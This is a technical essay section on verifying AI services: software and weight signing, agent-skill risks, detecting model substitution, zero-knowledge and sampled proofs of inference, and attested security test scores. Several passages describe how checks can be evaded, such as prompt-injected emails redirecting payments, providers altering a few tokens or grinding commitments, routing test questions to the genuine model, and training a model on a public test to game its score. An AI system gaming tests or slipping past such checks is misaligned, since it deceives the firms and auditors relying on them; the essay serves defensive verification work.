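Ranking the services by number of findings would be a mistake, because the reviews differed in scope and effort. Reviewers found eight high-severity issues in a system that Meta was about to offer to WhatsApp users, which is a good reason to commission reviews. The architecture looked much the same before they found the faults, so it shouldn't be relied on alone. At launch, Google's users depended on an auditor for assurance that Apple's users could partly check themselves.

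### Signed records for packages, weights and statements

The invoice assistant includes many files that its operator didn't write. With a signed provenance record, the operator can check where a file came from without rebuilding everything.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a common framework for code. Its first build level requires a record of how a package was built. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the project's own build scripts, so a malicious script should not be able to forge the record. The verifier still has to trust the build service, but a reproducible build would let the verifier check the service's work.

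Sigstore makes signing easier because developers don't have to guard a key for years. A developer or build service proves its identity through an existing account, receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes, and signs the file. A public log records the signature, and developers can search it for signatures that somebody else made in their name. Neither system helps much if an attacker takes over the genuine release process, as happened in the TanStack attack.

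Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The signer hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. If the assistant's measured code also reports the hashes of the weights it loads, an outsider can trace the running model to a named publisher. The signature does not show how the publisher trained the model or whether the weights contain a backdoor.

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF architecture for logging signed statements about products. Suppose an auditor signs the statement "we reviewed the image with measurement 9f3a… and found no serious flaws". A transparency service checks that the statement meets its registration rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. The auditor can't quietly withdraw the statement later if somebody finds a serious flaw. But the receipt only proves that the auditor made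 the statement, and the auditor may have been careless.

### Why a signed skill can still cause harm

Operators increasingly extend agents with skills, which are folders of plain-language instructions and sometimes programs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and that several dozen products have adopted it. Community marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones do not require a security review. One study scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A malicious campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole cloud credentials and other keys before anyone stopped it.

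A signature on a skill would show who published it and that nobody had altered it since. This would help against an attacker who tampers with another author's skill, but not against one who publishes a malicious skill under a new name.

Even when a skill's author is honest, their signature is little evidence of what the skill will cause. Suppose the firm installs a signed skill for managing suppliers that includes the instruction "When a supplier reports new bank details, update the record before paying." The instruction is harmless if a guardrail holds every changed account for a person to approve. Without that guardrail, anyone who can send a convincing email could use the instruction to steal a payment. The file and its signature are the same in both cases. In the notation r = f(x, s), the skill is only one part of the state s, and the result r also depends on the model, the other text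 it reads and the tools it may use.

A reviewer can usually work out from an ordinary program's code which operations it can perform, even though the program also depends on its surroundings. A skill has no built-in limit on what it can do. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill file runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional isolation. A skill can also include instructions for the agent to run a program that downloads more code, which a signature on the skill's folder does not cover.

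According to the paper, a central weakness is that skills don't have to come with a binding list of the files, tools and network connections they need. Without that list, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough. OpenAI's discontinued ChatGPT plugins did have a binding list of permitted operations, which reviewers checked before publication. Signing such a list along with the skill would be more useful than signing the instructions alone, provided that ordinary code enforces it. A verifier could then confirm that the supplier skill can read invoices but cannot change bank details, however the model interprets the instructions.

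### If nobody reads the code

Few people will read an agent's source code, and almost nobody will rebuild it before using it. An attacker might therefore expect a backdoor in a public program to go unnoticed. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for about five weeks, and an engineer discovered it only because remote logins had become about half a second slower.

A log still makes it harder for a dishonest operator to escape detection, because it preserves evidence for people who look later. In 2015, Google found in the certificate logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Nobody had inspected the certificate in advance. Investigators later found more problems, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

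The deterrent is greatest against long-running attacks. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an expert examines any given release closely enough to find a backdoor. An operator that includes a backdoor in a single release would probably escape detection, but an operator that keeps it in 50 releases would have about a 64% chance of getting caught if the examinations were independent. They are not fully independent, since reviewers tend to overlook the same things. But old releases remain available, and a researcher with better tools can examine them years later.

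A log also makes it harder to target one customer. Without a log, the operator could give a modified program only to the invoice firm and delete it the same evening. If the firm's software refuses unlogged versions, the operator has to enter the modified program in a log that competitors, journalists and security researchers can search. The risk of discovery may deter the operator from going after one firm's mail.

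This deterrent works only on someone who fears exposure. It has little effect on an attacker who has stolen an operator's release keys and doesn't care about the operator's reputation, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Users may not understand these limits. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a user study in which greater transparency made participants more comfortable sharing personal data, but which also found misconceptions about what transparency means.

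## Proving which model ran, and that it ran correctly

Reproducible builds and public logs can show the firm what the invoice assistant's own code does. But in its original form, the assistant sends every email to a language model on somebody else's machines, and the firm knows only the model's name. The company that serves the model, called the provider, may own it or only host or resell it. Either way, the provider can swap the model without changing the assistant's code, so the assistant's measurement stays the same.

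### Model substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model substitution for the practice of advertising one model and secretly serving another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model with different training, or a quantized copy, whose weights the provider has rounded to fewer bits to save memory and computing time. The obvious motive is to save money, though a provider may also reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded. For the invoice firm, substitution is a security problem as well as a billing problem, because some models resist prompt injection much better than others.

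There is evidence that some resellers substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where that access comes from. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints (each one model at one service) from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which is used to infer a model's identity from its answers, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence of which model is running, and the tests did not cover the other 14 services or companies that serve their own models.

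### Testing a model from outside

Cai and colleagues tested the main ways to detect model substitution using only a provider's API. Asking a model to identify itself worked badly. Models usually gave their family name, but fewer than 5% of their answers about details such as size were reliable, and a hidden system prompt could make one model claim to be another.

Earlier researchers trained classifiers that could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about the same as chance. Benchmark scores were not much more useful. On one multiple-choice exam, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.17% and its quantized copy 77.84%. A dishonest provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

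Another method, model equality testing, compares many answers from the suspect service with answers from a trusted copy. It had some success with larger models when every answer came from the quantized copy. When only 20% of the answers came from that copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

The strongest test compared log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. These scores change noticeably when the weights change. But the tester needs a copy of the weights for comparison, and the provider has to reveal the scores. As of March 2025, some major services, including Anthropic's, did not reveal them.

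Testing has since become cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a service to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can help identify the model. With 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models they priced, the test detected most full substitutions among 16 models. However, a harmless change to the system prompt can also make the test report a substitution, and a reseller that recognizes the questions can route them to the genuine model.

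The test also needs a trusted reference, normally the model owner's own service. With that reference, it can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest owner. Like every test of this kind, it evaluates a service from a sample of its answers, so it can't confirm that the right model produced a particular answer. The firm may need that confirmation, for example for the answer that authorized a payment.

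### Checking a computation without repeating it

In verifiable computation, a result comes with a proof that it was computed correctly. Checking the proof should take much less work than repeating the computation. A simple example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1970s check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in running a language model.

Suppose the provider multiplies a matrix of weights A by a matrix of inputs B and claims that the product is C. With rows separated by semicolons:

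- A = [1 2; 3 4]
- B = [5 6; 7 8]
- C = [19 22; 43 50]

The verifier picks a random vector r, here (1, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

- Br = (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31)
- A(Br) = (23 + 62, 69 + 124) = (85, 193)
- Cr = (19 + 66, 43 + 150) = (85, 193)

The two results agree. If the provider had claimed 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (85, 196) and the check would fail.

The provider must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r was (1, 3), it could claim a bottom row of 46 and 49, which is wrong but passes because 46 + 3 × 49 is also 193. Proof systems usually keep only the remainders after division by a large prime p. If the verifier then picks each entry of r at random from the p possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. For a prime near two billion, passing one check is very strong evidence that the product is correct.

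The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas the check takes about 50 million.

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to have the weight matrix A. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### From matrix products to a whole model

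A zero-knowledge proof that a model produced a given reply involves four steps.

1. **Commit to the weights.** The provider publishes a short commitment, such as the root of a Merkle tree, before it receives any requests.
2. **Express the model as arithmetic.** The provider rounds the weights and all intermediate values to whole numbers. Matrix products and additions then become equations directly. Other functions, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, have no simple equation, so the designers precompute them. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables of 65,536 entries, and the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in the table.
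3. **Prove the equations.** The provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate values. Random challenges then combine millions of equations into a few, much as r does in Freivalds' check. The provider answers by revealing a few combinations of the hidden numbers, together with evidence that they agree with the commitments. Random masking stops these combinations from disclosing the weights.
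4. **Verify.** Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check the result without a copy of the model.

In practice, the provider computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so no verifier has to be present. The provider cannot know a challenge before it has fixed its values. The proof is publicly verifiable because anyone can recompute the hashes later.

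A false equation can pass a check that compares only remainders. If the prime were 23, for example, 20 + 5 = 2 would pass, because 25 and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that a cheating provider could use such an equation to change the computation, and therefore adds limits that keep both sides of every equation below the prime.

NanoZK splits the proof by layer. If hₗ is the output of layer l and Wₗ its weights, the proof for that layer shows that

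hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁, Wₗ)

and includes commitments to hₗ₋₁ and hₗ. The verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Without this check, the provider could prove every layer honestly but on unrelated data. Once the model has run, different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

The proof must also cover the random numbers used to choose each word. If the provider could pick them freely, it could rerun the genuine model until it liked the reply, and then prove that reply. Solberg's system derives the random numbers from a value the client supplies.

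### What proofs of inference cost

The best-known figure for proving time comes from zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), which took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run through all the layers) of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one forward pass for each token it generates, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days to prove, according to an estimate repeated in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

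That estimate is probably far too high. Once a reply exists, a single forward pass over the whole text gives the model's prediction at every position, and one proof can cover that pass. Solberg reports that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Those ratios fit the published timings only if zkLLM's 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues' general-purpose compiler needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focused on much smaller models. In 2026, Solberg published results for a 32-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic introduced a system called FlashProve. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's description, except for the batch time, which follows from the reported speed of 111 tokens per second.

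| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Nvidia A100 GPU | 803 seconds per forward pass | – | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU, 32 threads | About 22 seconds | – | – |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | One CPU | 94 seconds | 5.7 KB | 1.7 seconds for the attention part |
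| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | One Nvidia H100 GPU | About 220 seconds | 18.8 MB per request | – |

Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model that anyone has proved ran correctly. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token, so the work per token is closer to that of a much smaller model. By default, FlashProve also checks only the token that follows each text, whereas Sable checks the whole reply.

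The NanoZK row covers much less than a language model. GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers of width 768, and Wang's figure of about 14 minutes for all of them is projected, not measured. Results also vary widely between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large version, with only 16 tokens of text and 32 CPU threads.

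Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as Solberg's own software takes to compute it. Solberg, who works for the company that developed Sable, puts the cost at 6.4 US cents for 4,096 tokens. If the invoice assistant called such a model ten times for each invoice, proving all the calls would take one GPU about 15 minutes and cost 64 cents. That is too long for a chat service, but the firm could hold a payment until the proof arrived. Attestation adds far less delay and cost, but the firm would have to trust the hardware.

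### The proved model and the served model

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers as it goes. Current proof systems instead prove a whole-number version of the model, and the two versions do not always agree. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If disagreements were independent from position to position, their text would differ after about seven tokens on average.

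A provider that wants to prove its replies must therefore serve the whole-number version. The loss of quality seems tolerable. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems. But security tests of the original do not automatically apply to the new version, which might be vulnerable to attacks that the original resisted.

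*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the floating-point computation itself. The provider publishes limits on the rounding error of each operation, and the proof shows that randomly selected parts of the computation stayed within those limits. Song is an independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have checked the results. The largest complete model in the main experiments has 4 billion parameters, and Song ran it only at a development setting.

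### Proofs of training

A proof that a model produced an answer doesn't show how the model got its weights. In principle, a developer could prove every step of training, which would show that the weights came from a declared procedure and a committed dataset. This could help rule out some kinds of tampering, such as secretly adding poisoned examples that teach a model to obey a hidden trigger.

Proving each training step takes too much computation to be practical for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. Training a large language model takes many thousands of steps, each involving far more arithmetic.

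zkLLMPoT lets a developer prove how well a finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. It does not prove how the model was trained, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer cannot adjust the weights to suit them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving took 131 seconds and verification less than half a second, but these times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The proved test score cannot reveal a hidden trigger that the auditor's texts do not contain.

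### Checking a sample of the computation

A provider can avoid most of the computation that proofs require by proving only part of its work, as long as it cannot predict which part. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this idea to individual layers, in models from GPT-2 up to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The result for the largest model comes from a single run.

The provider must not be able to influence the sample. If one of a model's 80 layers is wrong and a proof covers eight layers chosen at random, the provider has a 90% chance of escaping detection. If the sample is determined by hashing the provider's own commitment, the provider can also make harmless changes to the commitment and try again until the sample misses the bad layer. Using a public source of randomness to choose the sample after the provider has committed would prevent these retries. The main experiments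 in *Seal, Then Sample* did not use such a source.

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, described a method that needs no zero-knowledge proof. The provider records the trace, which is every intermediate value the model computed, and commits to it with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random value in the output and asks the provider to open it, along with the values and weights that produced it. It then checks that

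aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. Next it picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Following a path works better than checking scattered values, because the traces of two models tend to differ mainly in the later layers. A random check in an early layer would often pass even if the answer came from the wrong model. The provider commits to a trace in milliseconds, and the proofs are a few megabytes.

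This speed depends on an assumption about how the provider cheats. The main guarantee from Anchuri and colleagues, "other-model soundness", covers a provider that runs a substantially different model and presents that model's trace. The check also caught all three methods they tried for forging a trace. But they leave open whether it can stop every kind of cheating with language models, because a provider could alter the output in ways that checking random paths would rarely reveal.

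Song accepts a similar limit. At the default settings, FlashProve-Next tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering both limits to 10% makes a proof require about 6.6 times the resources. The system is explicitly not designed to catch small changes to the output when the provider has otherwise done all the work.

Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a provider that cuts costs than one that attacks a particular customer. If half of the computation is wrong, 100 random checks will almost certainly find an error, but if only one part in 1,000 is wrong, they will find it less than 10% of the time. A provider that wanted to steal from the invoice firm could run the right model for every email and change one account number.

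### Recomputing the answer

If a verifier has the weights, it can run the model itself and compare the results. But two honest runs often differ, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

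On a GPU, the order of additions can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling, and changing the order can slightly change how the result is rounded. These differences occasionally change which token is most likely, and every later token may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always took its most likely token. Special software can remove these differences on identical hardware, but providers often use several kinds of GPU.

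Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. The verifier runs the whole reply through its own copy of the model in one pass and computes, for each token, how far the total for the provider's choice falls below the total for its own.

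For example, suppose the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "approve" and 5.01 for "hold", and the provider chose "hold". The gap of 0.01 could easily be rounding error, but if the total for "hold" were 3.10, the gap of 1.92 would be suspicious. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a copy quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Cai and colleagues' text classifiers did much worse, though they were tested against milder quantization. Smaller changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different GPUs.

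TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks the model's internal values instead of its choices. For each part of a reply, the provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, and the verifier recomputes those values. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say that TOPLOC's single threshold misses subtle changes such as quantization. They also propose Activation-DiFR, which compresses the internal values differently and detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

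Records of internal values have a more serious weakness. They show that the model would compute those values when given the reply's text, but not that the model wrote that text. A provider could insert a false account number into a reply, run the genuine model over the altered text and send a valid record.

Token-DiFR would normally show a large gap at the false digits, since the genuine model would strongly prefer the correct ones. But it averages over many tokens, because one token usually carries too little information for a reliable decision, so a few false digits in a long reply might not change the average enough to be detected. Karvonen and colleagues describe alternative scores that give more weight to rare large gaps, and the firm would be wise to use one for payment orders.

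### When the weights are secret

Anyone with enough GPUs can check an open-weight model by recomputation, but only the owner and those it gives access to the weights can check a closed model this way. The public would then have to accept an auditor's verdict, as it does with a private audit. The auditor would also need the full input, including the firm's email and any hidden instructions the provider added. Anchuri and colleagues' method has a related problem, because every check reveals some of the weights.

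A zero-knowledge proof avoids these disclosures, but it shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. If a company commits to a small model and sells it under the name of a large one, every proof will still be valid. Anyone can detect this substitution if the large model's weights are public, by downloading them and recomputing the commitment. A closed model's commitment is weak evidence of which model ran until someone links it to other evidence, such as an auditor's signed statement about the weights or a proved test score.

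Even without such evidence, if the company publishes one commitment in a public log and proves every reply against it, the company cannot give the invoice firm a weaker model than its other customers get, or replace the model after an auditor has tested it.

This protection has to last as long as the service does, but issuing too many proofs can end it. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At the speed in the table, 1,000 GPUs would reach that limit in less than two days. The company would then have to publish a new commitment and prove that it contains the same weights as the old one. Without that proof, the company could change the model then without anyone noticing.

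## Proving that a system passed a security test

A commitment to a closed model's weights is more useful to the invoice firm if it comes with evidence of how the model performed against attacks. In property attestation, a test program runs alongside the model inside a TEE, which signs the score along with hashes of the model and the test. The owner does not have to reveal the weights. When the firm later uses the service, a second signed report can show whether the answers come from a model with the same hash.

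*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first framework of this kind, designed to make the claims in model cards checkable. A short program called a measurer computes a property, such as accuracy, inside an enclave. The verifier keeps a list of approved measurers and the property each may attest to. Without this list, an operator could write a measurer that always reported a perfect score and get a valid signature for it. The verifier also needs someone it trusts to vouch for the test data.

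The framework includes a simple security test for classifiers. The enclave makes slightly altered copies of the test inputs, designed to fool a classifier, then measures how many the model still gets right.

### Testing a model that the auditor cannot see

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply the idea to language models, in a setting where the owner and the auditor do not trust each other. The owner wants to hide the weights from the auditor, and the auditor wants to hide the test from the owner. Their protocol works as follows:

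1. An enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and attests its public key.
2. The owner and the auditor each check the report, then send the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in either file cannot interfere with the signing.
4. The enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test with a single overall score, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
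5. To serve users, the owner loads the model into a new enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the published one. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The signed data must include the score, or the operator could attach a better one. The paper's text does include it, but the pseudocode for the test lists only the two hashes, so a developer who followed the pseudocode literally would leave the score unsigned.

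The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an AWS Nitro enclave, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Nitro enclaves cannot use GPUs, so the model ran on a CPU with its weights quantized to 4 bits. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the unquantized model on an ordinary GPU. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU outside the enclave. The enclave only about doubled the cost of running on a CPU, so a confidential GPU should remove most of the difference.

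The protocol also lets an owner test a quantized copy and serve the full model, using a signed record that the copy came from the original, but this record does not show that the two are equally secure. The quantized model gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%), and the full model's rate was 2.6%. With only 12 failures, the quantized model's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.2%, so the test could not have detected a moderate difference. The firm should insist on a score for the exact weights that serve it.

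The design also assumes that every user session starts with empty memory. The invoice assistant keeps notes between tasks, so it could pass the test with no notes stored and fail later because of a note an attacker planted.

### Larger tests on confidential GPUs

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Nvidia H100 GPU and a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Its signed evaluation covers the model, the test data, the score, the GPU's own report and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

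They also deal with datasets too large for protected memory. If the data stays on an ordinary disk, the host could change a record after the TEE has hashed the dataset but before the test uses that record. Their software therefore hashes each record as it reads it, multiplies the hashes together, and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. If three records had the hashes 3, 5 and 4 and the prime were 23, the result would be 14 in whatever order the test read them. If the host replaced the third record with one that hashed to 6, the result would change to 21. Each hash also covers the record's position, so the host cannot supply one record when the program asks for another.

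The table compares the cost of proving a test score in these systems with an earlier one based on zero-knowledge proofs.

| Source | Largest language model or classifier tested | Hardware | Cost of proving the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Image classifier, 14.7 million parameters | Intel SGX | At most 0.35% more time |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, quantized | AWS Nitro, CPU only | 2.2 times the cost of the same CPU test outside an enclave |
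| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 | 0.1% to 2.5% of total time with test data in memory, 0.2% to 11.2% with data on disk |
| South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* | Small GPT-style model, 250,000 parameters | No TEE needed | 2,781 seconds per token |

The percentages for the two systems based on Intel TEEs exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because both papers compare the signed test with an unsigned one on the same protected machine.

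Proving individual answers can take more time. In a test by Chantasantitam and colleagues using Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer took 43.3 seconds with a proof and 14.5 seconds without one. Most of the extra time went to hashing the model. Spread over a session of 50 prompts, the proof added only about 13% to the total time.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin to check the protocol against an attacker who controls the host's software, disk and network. They exclude side channels and physical attacks, including memory interposers. The formal model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover an operator that can forge test scores by forging the processor's report and attaching a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

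### Proving a score without trusted hardware

South and colleagues avoid this dependence on hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs. The owner commits to the model's weights and produces a proof for each test answer. A final proof can then combine the answers into a score without revealing the answers themselves. Proving each token from their small language model took 2,781 seconds, so proving even 500 one-word answers would have taken about 16 days.

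Generating proofs has become much faster since then. At the speed and price that Solberg reports for Sable, generating proofs for 3,000 tests of 4,096 tokens each on a 32-billion-parameter model would take one GPU about three days and cost about $190. That is affordable for occasional testing, but Sable's proofs leak a little information about the weights.

Proving an agent's test result is harder because the test also needs a simulated mailbox, a simulated bank and a program that checks whether the attacker got paid. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with tests of code-writing models, where a private proof of the score would also have to cover running the generated code. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run all these programs without a special proof system, so it seems more practical for agents at present.

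### What 3,000 failed attacks show

Suppose an auditor sends the assistant 3,000 malicious emails inside a TEE, and none of them causes a false payment. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such attacks succeed. Over a million attack emails, this still allows about 1,000 thefts. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one success per million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

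The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor made the 3,000 emails by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates, the assistant might respond the same way to every email from a given template. The test would then be closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound would be about 9.5%.

An operator could also run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, each run of 3,000 trials has about a 5% chance of producing no successes. An operator that ran 50 such tests with fresh random numbers would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one clean, genuinely signed result. To prevent this, the auditor could announce each run in a public log before it starts and count any missing result as a failure. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a related protection for individual answers, in which the verifier publishes challenges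 that expire.

### An attacker who adapts

The 0.1% bound applies to emails drawn in the same way as the test emails. Write q(x) for the chance that email x causes a false payment, and D(x) for how often the auditor's method produces that email. The test estimates the average

Σ D(x) q(x)

But an attacker will look for the email with the highest q(x), however rarely the auditor's method would produce it.

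For example, suppose the assistant always obeys one strange phrasing, which appears in one out of every 10,000 emails the auditor might generate. A test of 3,000 emails has about a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it in every email, so a million emails could cause a million false payments instead of 1,000. The auditor's calculation would still be correct, but only for emails generated the way the auditor generates them.

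An attacker can practise without targeting the firm, because anyone can subscribe to the same assistant, connect it to a test mailbox and see which emails bring it closer to making a payment. Attestation even helps the attacker, because a matching hash confirms that they are practising on the version the firm uses.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* warns that a malicious developer can search for ways around a public guardrail and still present valid proof that the guardrail ran. Guardrails also miss attacks not designed to evade them. In the paper's tests, the safety model Llama Guard 3 detected only 54% of unsafe content.

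Auditors can make the test adaptive by including a second model that reads the assistant's replies and revises its attacks. The TEE could then sign a statement such as "this attack program, with 100 attempts per case, succeeded in none of 3,000 cases". This is better evidence than a score on a fixed list of emails. However, testing one attacker does not prove the security claim, which covers every attacker in class A. A better attack program, or a person with a new idea, might still succeed.

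### Public and secret tests

If the test is public, the model's owner can train the model on it. The model might learn to reject the 3,000 emails in the test without getting better at rejecting others. It would then get a perfect score, and the attestation of that score would be valid.

Attestable Audits hides the test from the system's owner. But the public sees only the test's hash, so it can't tell whether the test was difficult. An auditor who wanted to please the company could use 3,000 harmless emails, and the signed result would look the same as one from a difficult test. South and colleagues note that a score on a private benchmark means little by itself, but that the benchmark's hash can support comparisons. If two models took the test with the same hash and one scored much better, the public learns something about their relative performance without seeing the questions.

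Auditors could combine some advantages of both kinds of test by keeping a test secret until it has been used. The owner first commits to the model, the TEE runs the test, and then the auditor publishes the questions. Anyone can check that the questions match the test's hash and judge whether they were difficult. The auditor must write a new test each time, and publishing successful attacks helps criminals until operators fix the weakness.

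The auditor can also publish a program that generates test emails and take its random seed from a public source only after the owner has committed to the model. The public can inspect the program and recreate every email. The owner can still train against the program, but has to prepare for everything it could produce instead of 3,000 known examples. Neither method tests for kinds of attack the auditor did not think of.

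Secrecy creates a similar conflict when the evaluator is a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a hidden model to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring rules could tailor their applications to the model instead of improving their research, but rejected applicants need a way to check that the agency followed its own rules.

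In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt in advance. For each application, the TEE signs a record containing the scores and the time, along with hashes of the original file, a cleaned version of it and the full input to the model. An appeal board can use this record to check that the agency applied the declared rules to the right document.

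The cleaning step removes invisible text and reports possible prompt injections. It runs outside the TEE, so the board has to repeat it to confirm that the agency deleted nothing important. Bicakci gives no prototype or measurements and says that attestation cannot show that a score is fair. The design proves that the agency used its secret rules consistently, which is easier than proving that a secret test is good.

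### When a result expires

A test score applies only to the version tested, so the operator has to rerun the test after even a small update to the model's weights.

For an agent, the signed result should also cover the system prompt, the guardrail and the tools. A model that passed when it could only read invoices might fail once the operator lets it edit the list of suppliers. If the result covers only the model's hash, as in Attestable Audits, the operator can make this change and keep advertising the old score. Covering the whole configuration prevents this, but it also voids the score when the operator corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt.

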